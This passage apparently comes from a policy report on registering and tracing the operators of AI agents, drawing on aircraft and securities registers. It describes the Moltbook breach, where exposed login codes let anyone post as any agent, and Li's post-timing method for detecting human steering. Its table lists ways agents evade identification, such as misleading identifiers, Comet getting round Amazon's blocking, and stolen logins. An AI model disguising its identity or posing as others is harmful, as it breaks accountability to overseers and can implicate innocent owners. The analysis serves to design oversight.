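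Requiring owners to renew their aircraft registrations helps clear out neglected records, because registrations for aircraft that no longer exist expire when nobody renews them. It does much less to prevent deliberate concealment, since a front company can renew as easily as any other owner. The FAA extended the renewal period to seven years in 2023, which saves owners trouble but gives addresses more time to go out of date.

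Identity checks work better against front companies, but only if they identify the people behind them. From January 2024, the United States required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were the great majority. An aircraft owner, or a future provider of AI agents, can therefore still register through a US company whose real owner may not be on file with any federal agency.

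### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Anyone could watch, but only agents were supposed to post. A person claimed ownership of an agent by posting a code on the social network X, so the forum's record of who was behind it was essentially an X account and perhaps an email address.

Within days Moltbook was reporting 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read the forum's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he had been able to register a million in minutes.

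A company could reasonably run thousands of agents, so an average of 88 per owner isn't evasion in itself. Tracing an agent depends on whether its owner's entry leads to someone. An X account can be anonymous, and creating another takes little effort. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that 18% to 29% of agents, depending on the group, belonged to X accounts with no followers, which it interprets as disposable accounts. Some of these accounts may instead have belonged to people who joined X just to claim an agent, but those people would be nearly as hard to identify.

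Worse, the open database contained the login codes of every registered agent, so anyone who found it could post as any of them. Wiz also found that it could change other agents' existing posts. Tracing a harmful message could therefore have led to an owner who had nothing to do with it. The forum's operator fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first report, but nobody outside the company can be sure who used them before that.

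People could also post as agents on Moltbook without using AI. Comet allegedly made an agent look like a human visitor. Either kind of disguise leaves a false record of whether a person or an agent acted.

#### Looking for the humans

Li tried to recover some of the missing information from the timing of posts. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun, and woke at regular intervals of four hours or more. If a person told an agent to post, that would disrupt the regular timing. Li measured the irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. A score of zero means perfectly even gaps. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an agent running by itself, and scores above 1 as signs of human involvement.

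Of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% were classed as regular, 36.8% as irregular and 36.7% as ambiguous. An agent with three posts has only two gaps to compare, so some of these scores are very rough. Even a correct score shows only that somebody was probably steering the agent, not who it was.

However, timing can reveal shared control. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the data, often about 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator ran all four. A website that can't verify owners could use such patterns to decide which accounts to examine first.

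Moltbook's shutdown after the breach was also an accidental test of renewal. The site went offline for about 44 hours and canceled every agent's login code, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who were actively steering their agents came back first.

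That is plausible, but the outage could have produced part of the result. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. With nine normal gaps and the long one, the average gap is 8 hours and the standard deviation is 12, which gives a score of 1.5. If Li's scores include the outage, a perfectly regular agent that resumed posting promptly afterward would look as if a human were steering it.

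The reset was also a weak form of renewal for tracing owners, because it required no better proof of identity. It did require someone to be paying attention, which should remove abandoned agents. When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site had neither a limit on registrations, which would have made the count more meaningful, nor an identity check, which would have made owners easier to find.

### Which patterns have reached AI agents

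No US law yet requires operators of AI agents to register, so nobody can have violated that requirement. Evasion has already appeared in other forms that don't depend on a register.

| Pattern | Link it breaks | Seen with AI agents? | Countermeasure and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator doesn't register | Registration | Not in the US, where there is no duty yet | Penalties and leniency for self-reporting; effect on registration unmeasured |
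| System sends no identifier, or a misleading one | Capture | Yes: Muse and, by Amazon's account, Comet | Refusal of service; Comet got around it within a day, by Amazon's account |
| System uses an innocent person's identity | Naming | Yes: the stolen logins in the Hugging Face attack | Canceling stolen logins stops further use but doesn't identify the thief |
| Trader or customer acts through another firm's account | Naming | Yes, by Amazon's account: Perplexity's own Amazon accounts in 2024 | Broker monitoring; failed at Lek |
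| Trust or shell company is the registered owner | Naming | Predicted from aircraft | Renewal removes old entries; identity checks largely untested |
| Owner is known only by a throwaway account | Naming | Yes: probably some Moltbook owners | Limits and identity checks; Moltbook had neither |

Examples of deliberate attacks on the lookup itself are harder to find in any of the three regimes, perhaps because the SEC and the FAA hold the records. An AI agent's operator can make the lookup harder by spreading the agent's activity across companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with several model providers. That operator's motive is uncertain, and people also switch providers to save money or get a better model.

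Shell companies are the most predictable problem for a future agent register. They are cheap to form, and the draft AI AGENT Act doesn't require proof of identity. But this prediction is based on aircraft, which are expensive enough to justify paying for a trustee. Someone who runs a nuisance agent for a week may find it easier to use a browser-controlling agent that the bill doesn't cover.

Thresholds would be another weak point, because operators of AI agents could stay below them by splitting activity across accounts. A trader splitting trades to avoid the SEC's limits needs several brokerage accounts, and each broker has to verify the customer's identity, but an agent's operator could create a hundred copies under a hundred email addresses in an afternoon. If a law required registration only above a certain number of requests or purchases, enforcing it would mean adding up each person's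 activity across accounts, which would require the identity checks that the threshold was meant to spare small users.
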